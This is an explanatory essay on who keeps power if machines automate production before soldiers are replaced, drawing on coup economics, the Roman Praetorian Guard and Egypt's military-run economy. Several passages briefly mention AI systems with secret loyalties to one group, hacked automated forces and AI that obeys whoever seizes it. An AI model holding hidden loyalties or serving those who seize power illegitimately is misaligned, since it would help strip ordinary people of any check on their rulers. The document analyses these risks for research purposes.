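# Soldiers and police when production is automated before force

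## Who is still needed when machines do the work

Every government has so far needed large numbers of people to grow food, run power stations, pay taxes, staff offices and carry weapons. Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics has led researchers to ask how much influence ordinary people would keep over a state that no longer needed their work. Most of those who write about this expect machines to replace soldiers along with everyone else, but machines could come to do most productive work while the *security forces* (a state's army, police, paramilitary units and secret police) still consisted of people. Those people would then be the last large group that a ruler, or a small class of owners, could not do without.

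If production is automated before force, soldiers and police might go on drawing their pay, or they might make themselves a ruling class that lives on the proceeds of the automated economy. No such society has existed, so the evidence has to come from related cases: economists' models of rulers and their guards, armies that own companies, and the record of soldiers who refused to put down uprisings.

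### What rulers have needed people for

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask in *Gradual Disempowerment* how people might lose influence gradually, without machines suddenly seizing control. They write that states have relied on citizens for taxes, military service, and labour in the economy and administration. Following the social scientist Charles Tilly, they argue that this reliance pushed states towards institutions that include citizens and respond to them. A country that needed skilled workers and a motivated army had good reason to build schools and extend political rights.

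Each need also gave people *leverage*, the power to win concessions by withholding something a ruler needs. Workers can strike. Taxpayers can stop cooperating, and no revenue office could cope if most of them did. Officials can soften a harsh law when they apply it to actual people. Soldiers and police can refuse orders. Even dictators face some of this, since a totalitarian state still needs people to staff its security forces.

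An essay on AI and political power, *When The Future Doesn’t Need Us*, compresses the idea into a formula:

Power ⇔ (Violence ∨ Work) ∧ Coordination

A group has a say in how its state is run if its members can act together and can either fight or withdraw vital work. Medieval peasants grew all the food but were poor, scattered and illiterate, so they could not use their leverage. Soviet citizens could read and had telephones, but the state watched and censored every channel they might have used to organise. Workers in modern democracies do vital work and have the means to coordinate.

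The essay admits that the formula is rough, since priests, for example, have held power without fighting or working. The formula also implies that as rich countries moved from factories to services, their workers should have lost leverage and their politics should have hardened, but the opposite happened. The essay answers that the material part of an economy stays vital however small it gets. About 80% of the French economy is services, yet strikes in the remaining fifth can still paralyse the country. This may be right, but the essay concedes that it is hard to falsify, because it would fit any outcome until machines do all the material work.

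Still, the formula shows that if automating production removes "work", only groups that combine violence with coordination have any power left. An army has that combination by design, with its barracks, radios and chain of command. Finding new jobs would not help everyone else much. The essay describes a world of personal chefs, podcasters and fitness instructors in which a strike by all of them would have no effect.

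Some states already live on income that depends little on their citizens' work. Economists call this *rent*, meaning income that comes from controlling something and exceeds what it takes to get the work done. Oil revenue above the cost of pumping is the usual example. Kulveit and colleagues point to these "rentier states" as evidence that governments grow more independent of citizens when they need them less. People who pay no tax take less part in politics, and the state can spend its wealth on keeping the loyalty of important groups, including the military. An automated economy could work the same way on a much larger scale. Labour has received around 60% of US national income for over a century. If machines did that work, most of this income would go instead to whoever owned the machines, or to whoever could take them from the owners.

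### Three possible sequences

Machines could replace workers and soldiers in different orders, and the order decides who keeps leverage.

In the *production-first order*, machines replace most workers before they replace soldiers and police. Rulers then no longer fear a general strike, but they still fear a mutiny.

If force is automated before production, a ruler can put down a revolt with drones and robots while people still do most of the work. Workers keep their leverage after soldiers lose theirs, though a government with robot police would find strikes easier to break.

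If machines replace both groups together, nobody outside the small circle that commands the machines can withhold anything a ruler needs.

Production could be automated before force, but there are reasons to doubt that this order would last long. Like firms, states have competitors that push them to automate. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military leaders who compare people with faster and possibly cheaper machines will inevitably decide to replace the people. However, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that automated forces could make a seizure of power more likely, whether by foreign enemies, staff of the companies that build the systems, or politicians already in office. A cyber-attack is especially dangerous because the attacker can take control of the weapons, not just disable them. A ruler worried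 about these risks could reasonably prefer soldiers, who cannot be hacked. The possible gap between automating production and automating force also depends on how far armies and police have already automated.

### What human soldiers do to a government

Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways human security forces tie a government to human interests. First, if a government antagonises its forces too much, or does too much harm to the part of the population they come from, they can overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Second, soldiers and police have discretion and can refuse orders, either individually or as a whole organisation.

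Most writing on AI and power assumes that the forces will be machines, in which case both checks disappear. In the essay that gives the formula above, AI fights the wars and power stays with the few people who command it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines a dictator with robot police that follow every order. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) summarises work by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who worry about AI systems with secret loyalties to one person or group. *The Great Compression* (2026) predicts a "neo-feudal" order in which a tiny class owns the AI infrastructure. It expects this order to be unusually stable because the owners need no soldiers or police who might refuse orders or join a revolution. Some proposals try to build refusal into the machines. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, quoted in *Corporations Constituting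 Intelligence*, tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, as a human soldier "might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters".

If soldiers remain human, the neo-feudal order loses the feature that was supposed to make it stable, because the owners must keep tens or hundreds of thousands of armed people content, and those people can see how much the owners have. The checks that Kulveit and colleagues describe protect soldiers first, then the families and communities soldiers come from, and do little for anyone else. This hardly matters while the state also needs workers and taxpayers, because those people have leverage of their own. If production is automated before force, they would have none, and their safety would depend on how far soldiers identified with them and whether soldiers thought it worth sharing anything.

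### The guard that sold an empire

Soldiers and guards have turned on their employers many times. The best-known case is the Praetorian Guard, which gave its name to the practice. Augustus, the first Roman emperor, kept this bodyguard of several thousand men in and around the capital, while most of the army stood on distant frontiers. In AD 41 officers of the guard murdered the emperor Caligula. Guardsmen then found his uncle Claudius hiding in the palace, carried him to their camp and proclaimed him emperor. Claudius promised them 15,000 sesterces each, several years' pay, and Suetonius, in *The Life of Claudius*, calls him the first of the Caesars to buy the loyalty of the troops.

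It became customary for new Roman emperors to pay their soldiers, and refusing was dangerous. Galba, who took the throne in 68, declined to pay what a guard commander had promised in his name, and soldiers killed him within months. According to Cassius Dio, in *Roman History* (translation of 1927), Marcus Aurelius and Lucius Verus gave about 20,000 sesterces a man. When Pertinax became emperor at the start of 193, he offered 12,000, then found only a million in the treasury, enough to pay 83 guardsmen. He raised the rest by selling his predecessor's statues, weapons, horses and furniture. The guards got their money but still hated him because he had stopped them from plundering. About two hundred of them walked into the palace and killed him 87 days into his reign.

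The guards then auctioned the throne. Pertinax's father-in-law, Sulpicianus, was already inside their camp and bid from there. Didius Julianus, a rich senator, bid from outside the gates, and soldiers carried the offers back and forth. The price had reached 20,000 sesterces a man when Julianus raised it by 5,000 in one bid and won. Dio was a senator in Rome that year and is a good witness, but not a neutral one, because he had often appeared against Julianus in court and was afraid of him. Dio also reports that the guards had a motive besides money, since Julianus had persuaded them that Sulpicianus would avenge Pertinax.

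Julianus lasted about nine weeks. Three provincial governors, each with three legions and many foreign troops, were already trying to take the throne, and the guard was too weak to stop them. Septimius Severus, who governed Pannonia on the Danube, got to Rome first. Herodian writes in *History of the Roman Empire* (translation of 1961) that everyone deserted Julianus, who was weeping when his killers found him. Severus executed the guards who had murdered Pertinax. Dio writes that Severus summoned the rest to a meeting in the open, surrounded them, took their weapons and horses, and banished them from Rome. According to Herodian, Severus then built a new guard from the best soldiers of his own army. Until then the guards had come only from Italy, Spain, Macedonia and Noricum, and Dio complains that the newcomers were savage to look at and frightening to listen to. The guard survived until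 312, when Constantine defeated Maxentius, who held Rome. Zosimus writes in *New History* that Constantine abolished the praetorian troops and destroyed their fortresses.

A *praetorian class* here means a body of armed servants that uses its position to choose or replace rulers and to take a large share of national income. Rome's Praetorian Guard repeatedly chose and replaced rulers, but its hold on income was weaker, since it took large lump sums and left tax collection to the emperors it installed.

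The Roman story illustrates the *guardianship dilemma*, in which a force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove the ruler. *A Theory of Military Dictatorships* (Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni, 2010) argues that a powerful army is better at holding off democracy for a rich elite, but it either demands more in return or becomes more likely to take over. The paper cites Guatemala and El Salvador, where elites built armies to repress the poor and the armies grew strong enough to set up their own dictatorships in the 1950s. Costa Rica disbanded its army in 1949 and has stayed democratic. The comparison is only suggestive, because Costa Rica had also escaped the predatory strongmen who dominated much of Latin America in the nineteenth century.

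Security forces can use their position to stage a coup or to defect. A *coup* is an attempt by members of the state's own forces or elite to seize the government, as when the Praetorian Guard killed the emperor Pertinax and sold his throne. *Defection* is a refusal to defend a ruler against the population, and it ranges from standing idle to changing sides. Police defect, for example, when they stay in their vans while a crowd storms a ministry.

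### The argument in four steps

Acemoglu and colleagues open their paper with a line from the Italian political theorist Gaetano Mosca. The class that "bears the lance or holds the musket", Mosca wrote, regularly forces its rule on the class that works with the spade or the shuttle. "Regularly" is the word to question, because plenty of armies have propped up rulers without ruling. The same paper mentions Ferdinand Marcos in the Philippines and Alberto Fujimori in Peru, whose regimes had the army's backing but gave the military establishment no important decisions to make. For the production-first order to end in the rule of soldiers, four things would have to hold:

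1. The forces stay human, and for long enough to matter. If machines could replace them within a year or two of replacing the workers, soldiers would have little time to use their leverage, and rulers would have every reason to hurry.
2. They are indispensable. A ruler must need them against the population, against foreign enemies or against rivals at home, and must have no substitute, such as foreign troops.
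3. They can act together. Military discipline helps here, but the legions beat the guard in 193, and an army that splits into rival units can end up fighting itself over the spoils.
4. They can hold and run what they seize. Rome's guards never had to, because emperors did it for them. An automated economy might be easier to hold than a Roman province, with no workforce to resist the new owners. It might also be harder, if a few engineers could lock the soldiers out of the machines.

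Even if automating production put soldiers in a position to seize power, they would still have to want to. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* lists reasons why powerful AI might arrive without a political catastrophe, and considers inertia the most likely. It observes that retired people in Western countries have a great deal of power despite having no jobs, because the people with "the jobs and the guns" do not want chaos. Soldiers with good pay, a pension and civilian relatives might not want chaos in an automated economy either, at least while its owners kept paying them.

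## How much guards can demand

Soldiers and police might leave the owners of an automated economy alone as long as they were paid enough, so it matters how much that would be. People can command high pay because few others can do their job, as with surgeons, or because they could do a lot of damage if they were unhappy. Economists who study automation have written mainly about the first reason, scarcity, but the second matters far more when production is automated before force.

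### Pay for being hard to replace

Several recent models of partial automation are good news for people whose work machines cannot yet do. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat the economy as many tasks, all of them essential, so total output cannot exceed the output of the scarcest task. They call the tasks that lag behind "weak links". If a factory can make unlimited engines and bodies but has only ten people to fit windscreens, it can sell only as many cars as those ten can finish.

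As machines improve, the things they make become cheap, and more of the economy's income goes to whoever does the remaining work. Jones and Tonetti simulate a future in which machines never take over the last 3% of tasks. The share of income going to owners of capital, which was 42% in the US private business sector in 2023, eventually falls to zero. If machines take over every task, it rises to 100%. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth looks the same in both simulations for about 75 years.

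Gans and Goldfarb get a similar result for a single worker in *O-Ring Automation*. They assume that the quality of each task multiplies the quality of the others, so one botched task spoils the whole product. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker can spend more time on the rest, and pay can rise.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, separates "bottleneck" work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from work the economy can grow without. His examples of bottlenecks include energy, logistics, national security and policing. If the supply of a bottleneck stays fixed while everything else grows, its price "would inflate to exorbitant levels". Human soldiers in an otherwise automated economy seem to be such a bottleneck.

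However, Restrepo expects machines to take over every bottleneck eventually, after which nobody can earn more than the cost of the computing power that would do the same job. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*, reports Restrepo's view that if AI improves in sudden leaps, workers whose tasks machines cannot yet do will earn "large temporary wage premiums". Lichtenberg compares this with the data centre boom, where construction workers earn about 32% more than on other sites and some electricians make $260,000 a year.

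A premium for soldiers could last longer than most, because much of their work is physical. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) starts from the old observation that walking and handling objects, which people find easy, are hard to automate. If computing power has a ceiling, an essential physical job could stay human because automating it would take too much of it. If computing power grows without limit, the job stays human only if no amount of computing could do it. Chasing a suspect up a staircase could probably be automated, but only with a lot of computing power.

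But electricians earn so much because there are too few of them, and an economy that needs few workers will have no shortage of people who want to be soldiers. Jones and Tonetti's result is about labour as a whole. In their model anyone can do any of the remaining human tasks, so people who lose their jobs to machines move into these weak links and share the income there. A ruler who needs only one person in a hundred to carry a weapon can hire from the other ninety-nine, so soldiers' wages would fall towards the least that unemployed people would accept.

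Better military software could increase the number of people competing for guard jobs. Autor and Thompson (2026) argue that automation raises wages in an occupation when it leaves the expert tasks to people, and lowers wages when it takes over those tasks, because less expert people can then do the job. If software plans the patrol and identifies the suspect, the guard may only have to stand at a gate with a rifle.

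Several things limit how far a ruler can rely on the queue of applicants. Training a rifleman takes months, and training a pilot or a good sergeant takes years. Soldiers fight better beside people they know, so a ruler cannot replace a battalion during a crisis. Rulers also distrust most applicants. McMahon and Slantchev (2015) note in *The Guardianship Dilemma* that Saddam Hussein recruited heavily from his own Sunni Arab minority for Iraq's security forces. But even if a ruler trusted only one person in ten, a force of 1% of the population would still have ten trusted people for every post.

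The queue would be much shorter if the state needed a huge number of guards. The economists Samuel Bowles and Arjun Jayadev use the term *guard labour* for soldiers, police, private security guards and others who keep people in line. On Econlib, they estimate that it employs about one in four US workers, four times the share in 1890 and more than twice the share in Sweden. Petach and Wilson (2024), in *The Rise of Guard Labor in the United States*, calculate that it grew from 19.5% to 29.4% of the US labour force between 1950 and 2017. But these figures include workplace supervisors, whom a factory with no workers does not need. The armed part is much smaller.

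Scarcity alone would probably give ordinary soldiers modest pay, with a premium for pilots, senior sergeants and other specialists. But serving soldiers might be able to demand more because they have weapons and the people waiting for their jobs do not.

### Pay for not staging a coup

A ruler who replaces expensive soldiers with cheap ones still risks a coup, because the new soldiers can stage one as soon as they have weapons. Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni built their model of military dictatorship around this problem. In the model, every poor citizen would like to join a ruling army, but the army does not recruit because newcomers would reduce the existing soldiers' shares.

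The model has three groups. A rich elite runs the country at the start. Ordinary citizens are the majority and produce less per head. Soldiers come from the citizens, produce nothing and live on taxes. In a democracy the citizens would tax the elite to pay for public services, so the elite wants to prevent democracy and needs an army to do it.

The elite have three options. They can go without an army and let democracy arrive peacefully. They can build an army, pay it nothing extra and risk a coup. Or they can build an army and pay the *loyalty wage*, the lowest pay at which soldiers do better by serving than by attempting a coup. (Economists call this an efficiency wage.)

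In the basic version, the elite never risk withholding the loyalty wage. Soldiers who don't receive it always attempt a coup, which disrupts production for a while. Afterwards the elite live under either the soldiers or a democracy, so they would have done better to accept democracy at the start. In an extended version, the elite are vulnerable to a coup only some of the time, and they have to set soldiers' pay before they know whether this is one of those times. The risk can then be worth taking, and they sometimes choose to pay nothing.

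For the soldiers, it comes down to comparing a year's pay with what a coup would bring. The loyalty wage is

w = βγ·w(M) + β(1−γ)·a

where

- w is the yearly pay that keeps a soldier loyal.
- γ (gamma) is the chance that a coup succeeds.
- w(M) is what each soldier would receive per year under military rule. The soldiers would tax as much as they could, spend nothing on public services and share the money equally.
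- a is what an ordinary citizen receives per year in a democracy, counting public services. If the coup fails, the country becomes a democracy, the army disbands and the soldiers live on this.
- β (beta) is how much a soldier values next year's income compared with this year's. At β = 0.95, 100 coins next year are worth 95 now. It appears because soldiers who attempt a coup lose this year's pay and get nothing until next year.

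A soldier who stays loyal this year can still attempt a coup next year, so the owners only have to pay for a year's delay, not for everything a coup would bring over a lifetime. The delay is worth the average income a coup would bring in one year, where that income is w(M) with probability γ and a with probability 1−γ.

The wage does not depend on how often repression fails, because soldiers can also attempt a coup against the new democracy. If they expect that democracy to disband them, they can demand much more from it, since they do not believe its promises of future pay. McMahon and Slantchev doubt this part of the argument because a government cannot disband an army overnight, so the danger of a coup should keep wages high in the meantime.

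### Treating machines like an oil field

Acemoglu and colleagues then add a natural resource such as oil, which gives the elite a fixed income every year. Soldiers who seized power would take all this income, and so would a democracy. In the model, they can do so without any economic loss, because taxing oil does not reduce the amount in the ground.

Oil makes a coup more attractive, so it raises the loyalty wage. Its effect on whether the elite uses force to keep power is less clear, because the elite has more to protect, which makes an army more useful, but the army also has more to steal. Which effect is stronger depends partly on the army's size, because each soldier in a larger army would get a smaller share of the oil money after a coup. Once the army and the oil income are both large enough, more oil makes the elite more likely to use force.

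Acemoglu and colleagues wrote about oil and minerals. Applying their extension to machine output goes beyond their paper, and so do the calculations below. The comparison is reasonable because robots, like oil wells, do not work less when taxes rise. Machines wear out, so "output" here means what is left after repairs and replacements.

Suppose machines produce everything. Total output is 100 a year and the population is 1, so average income is also 100. The security forces are 1% of the population, β is 0.95 and a coup has a 30% chance of success.

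- After a successful coup, 0.01 of the population would share 100, so each soldier would receive 10,000.
- After a failed coup, a democracy would spend the whole output on its citizens, so each ex-soldier would receive 100.
- The loyalty wage is 0.95 × 0.3 × 10,000 + 0.95 × 0.7 × 100, or about 2,917.

Each guard earns about 29 times the average income, and the whole payroll takes about 29% of output.

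Cutting the forces to a tenth of that size saves the owners almost nothing if the smaller force is just as likely to succeed in a coup. If the guards are 0.1% of the population, each could gain 100,000 from a coup, so the loyalty wage rises to about 286 times average income and the payroll is still about 29% of total income. The payroll depends on the risk of losing the machines, which is the same however few guards share the money.

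Now suppose that people do the work. Average output is still 100, an ordinary worker produces 80 and the rich produce more. The government can collect at most 40% of output, because people who pay higher taxes work less or hide their income. This limit is realistic. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, quote a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the largest share of national income that taxes on labour can raise:

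(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks as taxes rise. If labour receives 60% of income and ε is 0.8, the limit is about 41%.

Soldiers who seized this economy could take only about 40 a year in total, or 3,968 each. An ex-soldier in a democracy would get 88, with 48 from after-tax wages and 40 from public services. The loyalty wage is then about 1,189 and the total payroll about 12.

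The payroll is more than twice as large in the automated economy because soldiers could take all of the output instead of two fifths. Workers produce less if an army taxes them too heavily, which limits how much it can take, but machines do not produce less when their output is taxed.

The payroll also depends heavily on how likely a coup is to succeed. The table gives the payroll as a percentage of total output, for forces that are 1% of the population.

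| Chance that a coup succeeds | Payroll when people do the work | Payroll when machines do the work |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5 | 10.4 |
| 30% | 11.9 | 29.2 |
| 50% | 19.3 | 48.0 |

The owners would probably agree to pay 29%. If they gave up their army, they would keep the machines' output for one more year and then lose all of it to a democracy. If they paid the guards, they would keep about 71 a year until repression failed. On these numbers, paying is better unless repression would fail in more than about 69% of years. The model leaves out the option of giving ordinary people enough money that they stop demanding democracy. Even then, the guards could still stage a coup and would want to be paid not to.

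The guards in this example take a large share of national income without replacing anyone. They would have the wealth of a praetorian class but would still be employees.

### What could make guards cheaper

These figures are probably too high, because the same model overstates what soldiers earn now. Most states spend a few per cent of national income on their armed forces, including equipment. If soldiers' pay is 1.5% of output when people do the work, the formula implies that a coup has about a 2% chance of success. At that chance, the payroll in the automated economy would be about 2.6% of output. Guards would earn two or three times the average income, enough to be comfortable but not to make them a ruling class.

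But automation could make coups more likely to succeed. In March 1920 soldiers seized Berlin in the Kapp Putsch, and a general strike helped defeat the coup within days. The public could not defend itself with a strike if production were automated.

The model also assumes that soldiers care only about their average income, so a 30% chance of 10,000 is as good as a certain 3,000. Most people would take the certain money. A simple adjustment is to value income by its square root, so that someone needs four times the money to be twice as happy. The payroll in the automated economy then falls from 29 to about 12. It falls further, to about 8, if plotters who fail are left with nothing, and could be lower still if they face execution, as in many real coups.

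Officers and ordinary soldiers would not share the money equally either. Acemoglu and colleagues treat the army as one group that wants high wages for everybody, but they admit that real armies are more likely to want high incomes for senior officers and larger defence budgets. If officers could carry out a coup alone and keep the proceeds, the owners would still owe about 29% of output, but to far fewer people. Ordinary soldiers might then earn little more than the people in the queue.

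But officers usually need their soldiers to follow them. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest studying whether an elite could buy the loyalty of only part of the army. Owners could pay ordinary soldiers well enough that they refuse to join their officers, or favour one regiment that would fight the others. Either would make a coup less likely to succeed, so owners would spend less on military pay overall.

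### Outside enemies

McMahon and Slantchev argue that serious threats make armies more loyal to their rulers, because a general who takes over the government also takes over its enemies. Most writers on the guardianship dilemma assume instead that a serious threat makes an army more dangerous to its ruler.

In their model a ruler chooses a general and gives the general an army. The general decides whether to attempt a coup, and whoever is in charge afterwards has to face the outside threat. This can be a foreign army or a domestic rebellion. If ruling the country is worth 1 and being a loyal general is worth b, a coup is worth attempting when

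(chance of beating the threat) × (chance that the coup succeeds − b) > c

where c is the cost of attempting a coup. Suppose a coup has a 75% chance of success, a loyal general gets 0.3 and the cost is 0.2. If the army has a 75% chance of beating the outside threat, the left side is about 0.34 and the general attempts a coup. If the enemy is so strong that the army would beat it only one time in three, the left side falls to 0.15 and the general stays loyal.

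McMahon and Slantchev also show that a ruler who knows how serious the threat is can always find a mix of rewards and limits on the army that keeps it loyal. The danger comes when the generals know more about the threat than the ruler does. A ruler who prepares for a strong enemy may end up with a large army and no enemy to keep it busy. AI might help by giving rulers their own estimate of the threat.

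The objection is strongest when the threat is a foreign invader, who would be as dangerous to generals as to the owners they replaced. It is weaker when the threat is an uprising. The model assumes that the threat is the same size whoever rules, but a crowd that hates the owners might welcome soldiers who took the machines and gave everyone a larger allowance, so a coup could remove much of the threat.

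The cost of a coup, c, is measured against the value of ruling, so if automation makes a country far richer while the risks of plotting stay about the same, c becomes very small. If c is zero, the general stays loyal only if b is at least as large as the chance that a coup succeeds, however strong the enemy is. In Acemoglu and colleagues' formula, the guards' share of output in an automated economy is likewise close to their chance of success. So outside enemies could keep guards' pay low in a moderately rich country, but would probably do less to limit it in a country so rich that ruling it is worth almost any risk.

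### Running what they seize

All of these figures assume that machines would keep working for soldiers who seized them. *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, an essay on AI and ownership, argues that getting them to do so would be easy. States that respect property do better today because people stop working hard when they expect someone to take what they produce. An obedient AI system would go straight back to work for its new owner, and the essay compares it to bees that keep making honey after the beekeeper takes it. Soldiers would not need to know how to run a company, because the AI would already be running it.

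The essay is about governments that take over companies while machines do the fighting, but its argument about obedient AI also applies to human soldiers. The argument assumes that the AI obeys whoever controls it. Companies could train AI systems to refuse to work for people who seized them by force, much as Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately. Owners could also build in a remote shutdown, but it would be hard to use because it would destroy their own income and perhaps everyone's food supply. Soldiers might also be able to arrest the few people who knew the codes, unless those people were abroad.

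Even if the machines kept working, soldiers might run them badly. They might give the best factories to friends or neglect repairs, and foreign suppliers might refuse to sell them chips. This reduces the pay guards can demand, because only the output that survives a coup is worth seizing. In the example with a 30% chance of success, the payroll is about 29% of output if everything keeps working, about 15% if half the output survives, and 3.5% if only a tenth does. Owners could therefore save a lot on guards' pay by making their machines hard to steal.

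Soldiers who doubted they could run the machines would have little reason to seize them. They could leave the owners in charge and ask for a larger share.

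## How Egypt's army turned force into income

Egypt already has an arrangement of this kind. Private firms produce most of the country's output, and the armed forces take a share by controlling land, permits and public contracts. Egypt is a clear example of a *military-run economy*, in which the armed forces own companies, control land or manage public contracts on a large scale. Much of what outsiders know about the Egyptian military's role in the economy comes from Yezid Sayigh, a researcher at the Malcolm H. Kerr Carnegie Middle East Center in Beirut.

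### From arms factories to seaside land

The army first went into business to supply its own large standing force. According to Jadaliyya, an online magazine about the Middle East, the army also needed income to make up for the military's shrinking share of public spending after Egypt signed a peace treaty with Israel in 1979.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) described the main military business groups in a July 2025 staff report. Egypt, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar set up the Arab Organization for Industrialization in 1975 to develop an Arab arms industry. Egypt has owned it alone since 1993, and its best-known civilian products are home appliances. The National Service Projects Organization (NSPO) was founded in 1979 to make the armed forces financially independent and sell their surplus goods to the public. A 1982 decree created the Armed Forces Land Projects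 Agency to manage the sale of military land.

As Egypt sold public assets and opened its markets in the 1990s and 2000s, the military kept its influence by taking on private partners, according to a Carnegie Endowment comparison of Egypt and Turkey. From the 1990s, the military's companies also became a way to keep officers loyal.

The army's economic role expanded greatly after July 2013, when the army removed the elected president, Mohamed Morsi. The defence minister, Abdel-Fattah al-Sisi, became president the next year. In *Egypt's Military Landlord Economy and its Limitations*, Sayigh (2026) gives three reasons why Sisi then gave the armed forces so much work. He wanted to show foreign investors that Egypt was open for business, he needed money for an empty treasury, and he trusted officers' skills, discipline and loyalty.

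About three quarters of military companies make only civilian goods, including all those founded since 2013. This contradicts what officers had long said, that their factories were only using capacity left over from defence work. Private firms also already dominated almost every sector the army entered, so it was not stepping in where private business was missing.

At first, several military agencies rushed into the same markets and duplicated each other's projects. Since about 2020, the most successful agencies have turned to what Sayigh calls "landlord capitalism". They earn rent by managing and leasing state assets, especially land, and leave most production to others.

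### Land and permits

The Egyptian state holds about 94% of the country's land. Anyone who wants to use that land for a civilian purpose, such as a hotel, needs approval from several government bodies. One of them is the Ministry of Defence, which can charge for its approval because it can block the project.

Since 2016 Sisi has widened this power by declaring most national highways to be areas of strategic military importance, along with parts of the Mediterranean and Red Sea coasts and dozens of islands. Companies pay the ministry to open a service station or put up a billboard on this land. They can lease the land but not buy it, so the military keeps permanent control. The ministry also charges tolls at quarries and mines. Some of the money apparently never reaches any official account, because the branches of the armed forces are said to divide stretches of highway among themselves and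 charge investors off the books.

The army collects rent inside the cities too. In 2020 the prime minister gave the Land Projects Agency control of a 44-kilometre stretch of the Nile through Greater Cairo, where it charges for moorings and has auctioned leases for restaurants and leisure businesses. The Ministry of Defence also owns 51% of the company behind the New Administrative Capital, a new seat of government expected at its launch to cost $45 billion. Civilian ministries that move there pay the company rent for their offices.

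The state also raises the price of desert land by choosing it as the site of a new city, even before anyone builds there. The biggest deals are on the north coast, where the United Arab Emirates put $35 billion into the Ras El-Hekma resort in 2024 and Qatar backed a $29.7 billion project at Alam al-Roum the next year. The army does not keep all of this money, as half the proceeds of the Ras El-Hekma sale went to the finance ministry to reduce debt.

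An investor who has a dispute with a military landlord has little recourse. Civilian courts do not hear business disputes with the military, and several military agencies take claims against their tenants to military courts. Investors therefore rely on connections or bribes, which gives officers another source of income.

### Contracts, taxes and cheap labour

A 1998 law lets ministries and military bodies award contracts by "direct order", without competing bids. The president can also give a project to a military agency without a tender by labelling it "national". Military agencies managed about a quarter of publicly funded construction between 2013 and 2018, and between 28% and 38% in 2019 and 2020. The Armed Forces' Engineering Authority, which does most of this work, has published no comprehensive figures since.

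Private contractors do the building, and the military agency takes a management fee out of the project's budget. Government and business insiders put the fee at anywhere from 5% to 35% of the budget, and there is no official scale. Budgets also stay the same when materials or imports become more expensive, so contractors absorb the increase and sometimes lose money.

The IMF lists tax exemptions, prime locations, easier licensing and low-cost labour as advantages of Egypt's military companies. Egypt formally ended the tax exemptions of state companies in 2023, but military entities kept theirs. The low-cost labour includes conscripts, who, according to Sayigh, work in NSPO companies. Their compulsory service thus helps to produce income that goes mostly to their superiors.

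Retired officers hold posts throughout the civil service, where they can influence contracts, licences and customs clearance. Others sit on company boards. Some serving officers use their position to get board seats or shares in start-ups, or to trade on inside information about where the state will build next.

About a hundred military companies operate in manufacturing, retail, mining and services, but their market share is too small to shape any sector except steel and cement. Of the 20 companies that the Ministry of Military Production supervises, a quarter made a profit in 2019–20, a quarter made a loss and half broke even. The profits came to 329 million pounds, roughly $20 million at the time, which is tiny compared with a single resort deal. Even a company that only breaks even can pay its directors well, and Sayigh concludes that the companies survive mainly because they provide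 jobs and patronage for senior officers.

### The air force's farms

The most successful of the new landlords is Mustaqbal Misr ("Future of Egypt"), an authority that grew out of the air force. It started in 2017 as a desert farming project, according to The National's *IMF reaches deal with Egypt to unlock $2.3bn* (2026), and became an agency by presidential decree in 2022. Military and civilian bodies prepare the land with roads, power and water, and Mustaqbal Misr then leases it to private growers while keeping overall control. In early 2025, a media outlet tied to Egypt's intelligence service described it as supervising half of all cultivated land. "Supervising" is vague and the outlet had reason to flatter the agency, but Sayigh also estimates that military-managed schemes cover about half.

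Only large tenants can afford the minimum investment. Small farmers have lost water to the big schemes, and drainage from reclaimed land has flooded some of their fields. The rural sociologist Saker al-Nour, whom Sayigh quotes, argues that the military makes its money here by deciding who may farm.

Mustaqbal Misr has moved from growing food to controlling its supply. In 2024 it took over state wheat buying in Egypt, one of the world's largest wheat importers. It bought a majority of the state commodity exchange in 2025, and in 2026 Sisi gave it sole control of rice exports. It also oversees Carry On, a brand that brings together about 50,000 shops and ration distributors serving 60.8 million customers. Officers who can decide what more than half the population finds in the shops have leverage that depends little on armed force.

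Its director, Colonel Bahaa el-Ghannam, an air force pilot, claims that it saved or earned $4.3 billion in foreign trade between 2018 and 2024. Outsiders cannot check this. The presidency's website puts the cost of preparing one million feddans (slightly more than a million acres) at 8 billion pounds, while Sisi has spoken of 200 to 250 billion, at least 25 times as much. Any calculation of profit depends on which figure is right.

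### What the president gets

President Sisi decides which parts of the military prosper. He let Mustaqbal Misr take over desert farming, lakes and other projects from the NSPO, an older and less successful agency. Mustaqbal Misr also displaced Sons of Sinai, a company whose owner probably represents the commercial interests of Military Intelligence, in rice exports. An officer who wants a share of this income therefore has to stay in Sisi's favour.

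However, Sisi also depends on the officers. His final term ends in 2030, and Sayigh expects him to seek a constitutional amendment that would let him run again. He needs the army's support for this. *The Egyptian political economy under al-Sisi* (2023), from the Dutch international relations institute Clingendael, advises European governments to expect little reform in sectors where the army is already strong, such as construction, and to concentrate on keeping it out of sectors where it is mostly absent, such as manufacturing and information technology.

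In effect, Sisi rewards officers for their loyalty with land, contracts and company posts. These rewards cost the budget less in any one year than salaries, are harder for the public to see, and let him favor some officers over others. They also give officers a reason to defend Sisi in particular, because a successor could cancel the decrees that grant them.

In July 2026 Sisi approved a law that made Mustaqbal Misr a special economic authority that answers only to him. The law formally makes it a civilian body. It is exempt from taxes and government regulations, can set its own salaries and profit-sharing, and may create two sovereign wealth funds. The change may strengthen Sisi as much as the officers, because he can use the agency to reward people without going through the defence ministry.

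### How much of the economy the army has

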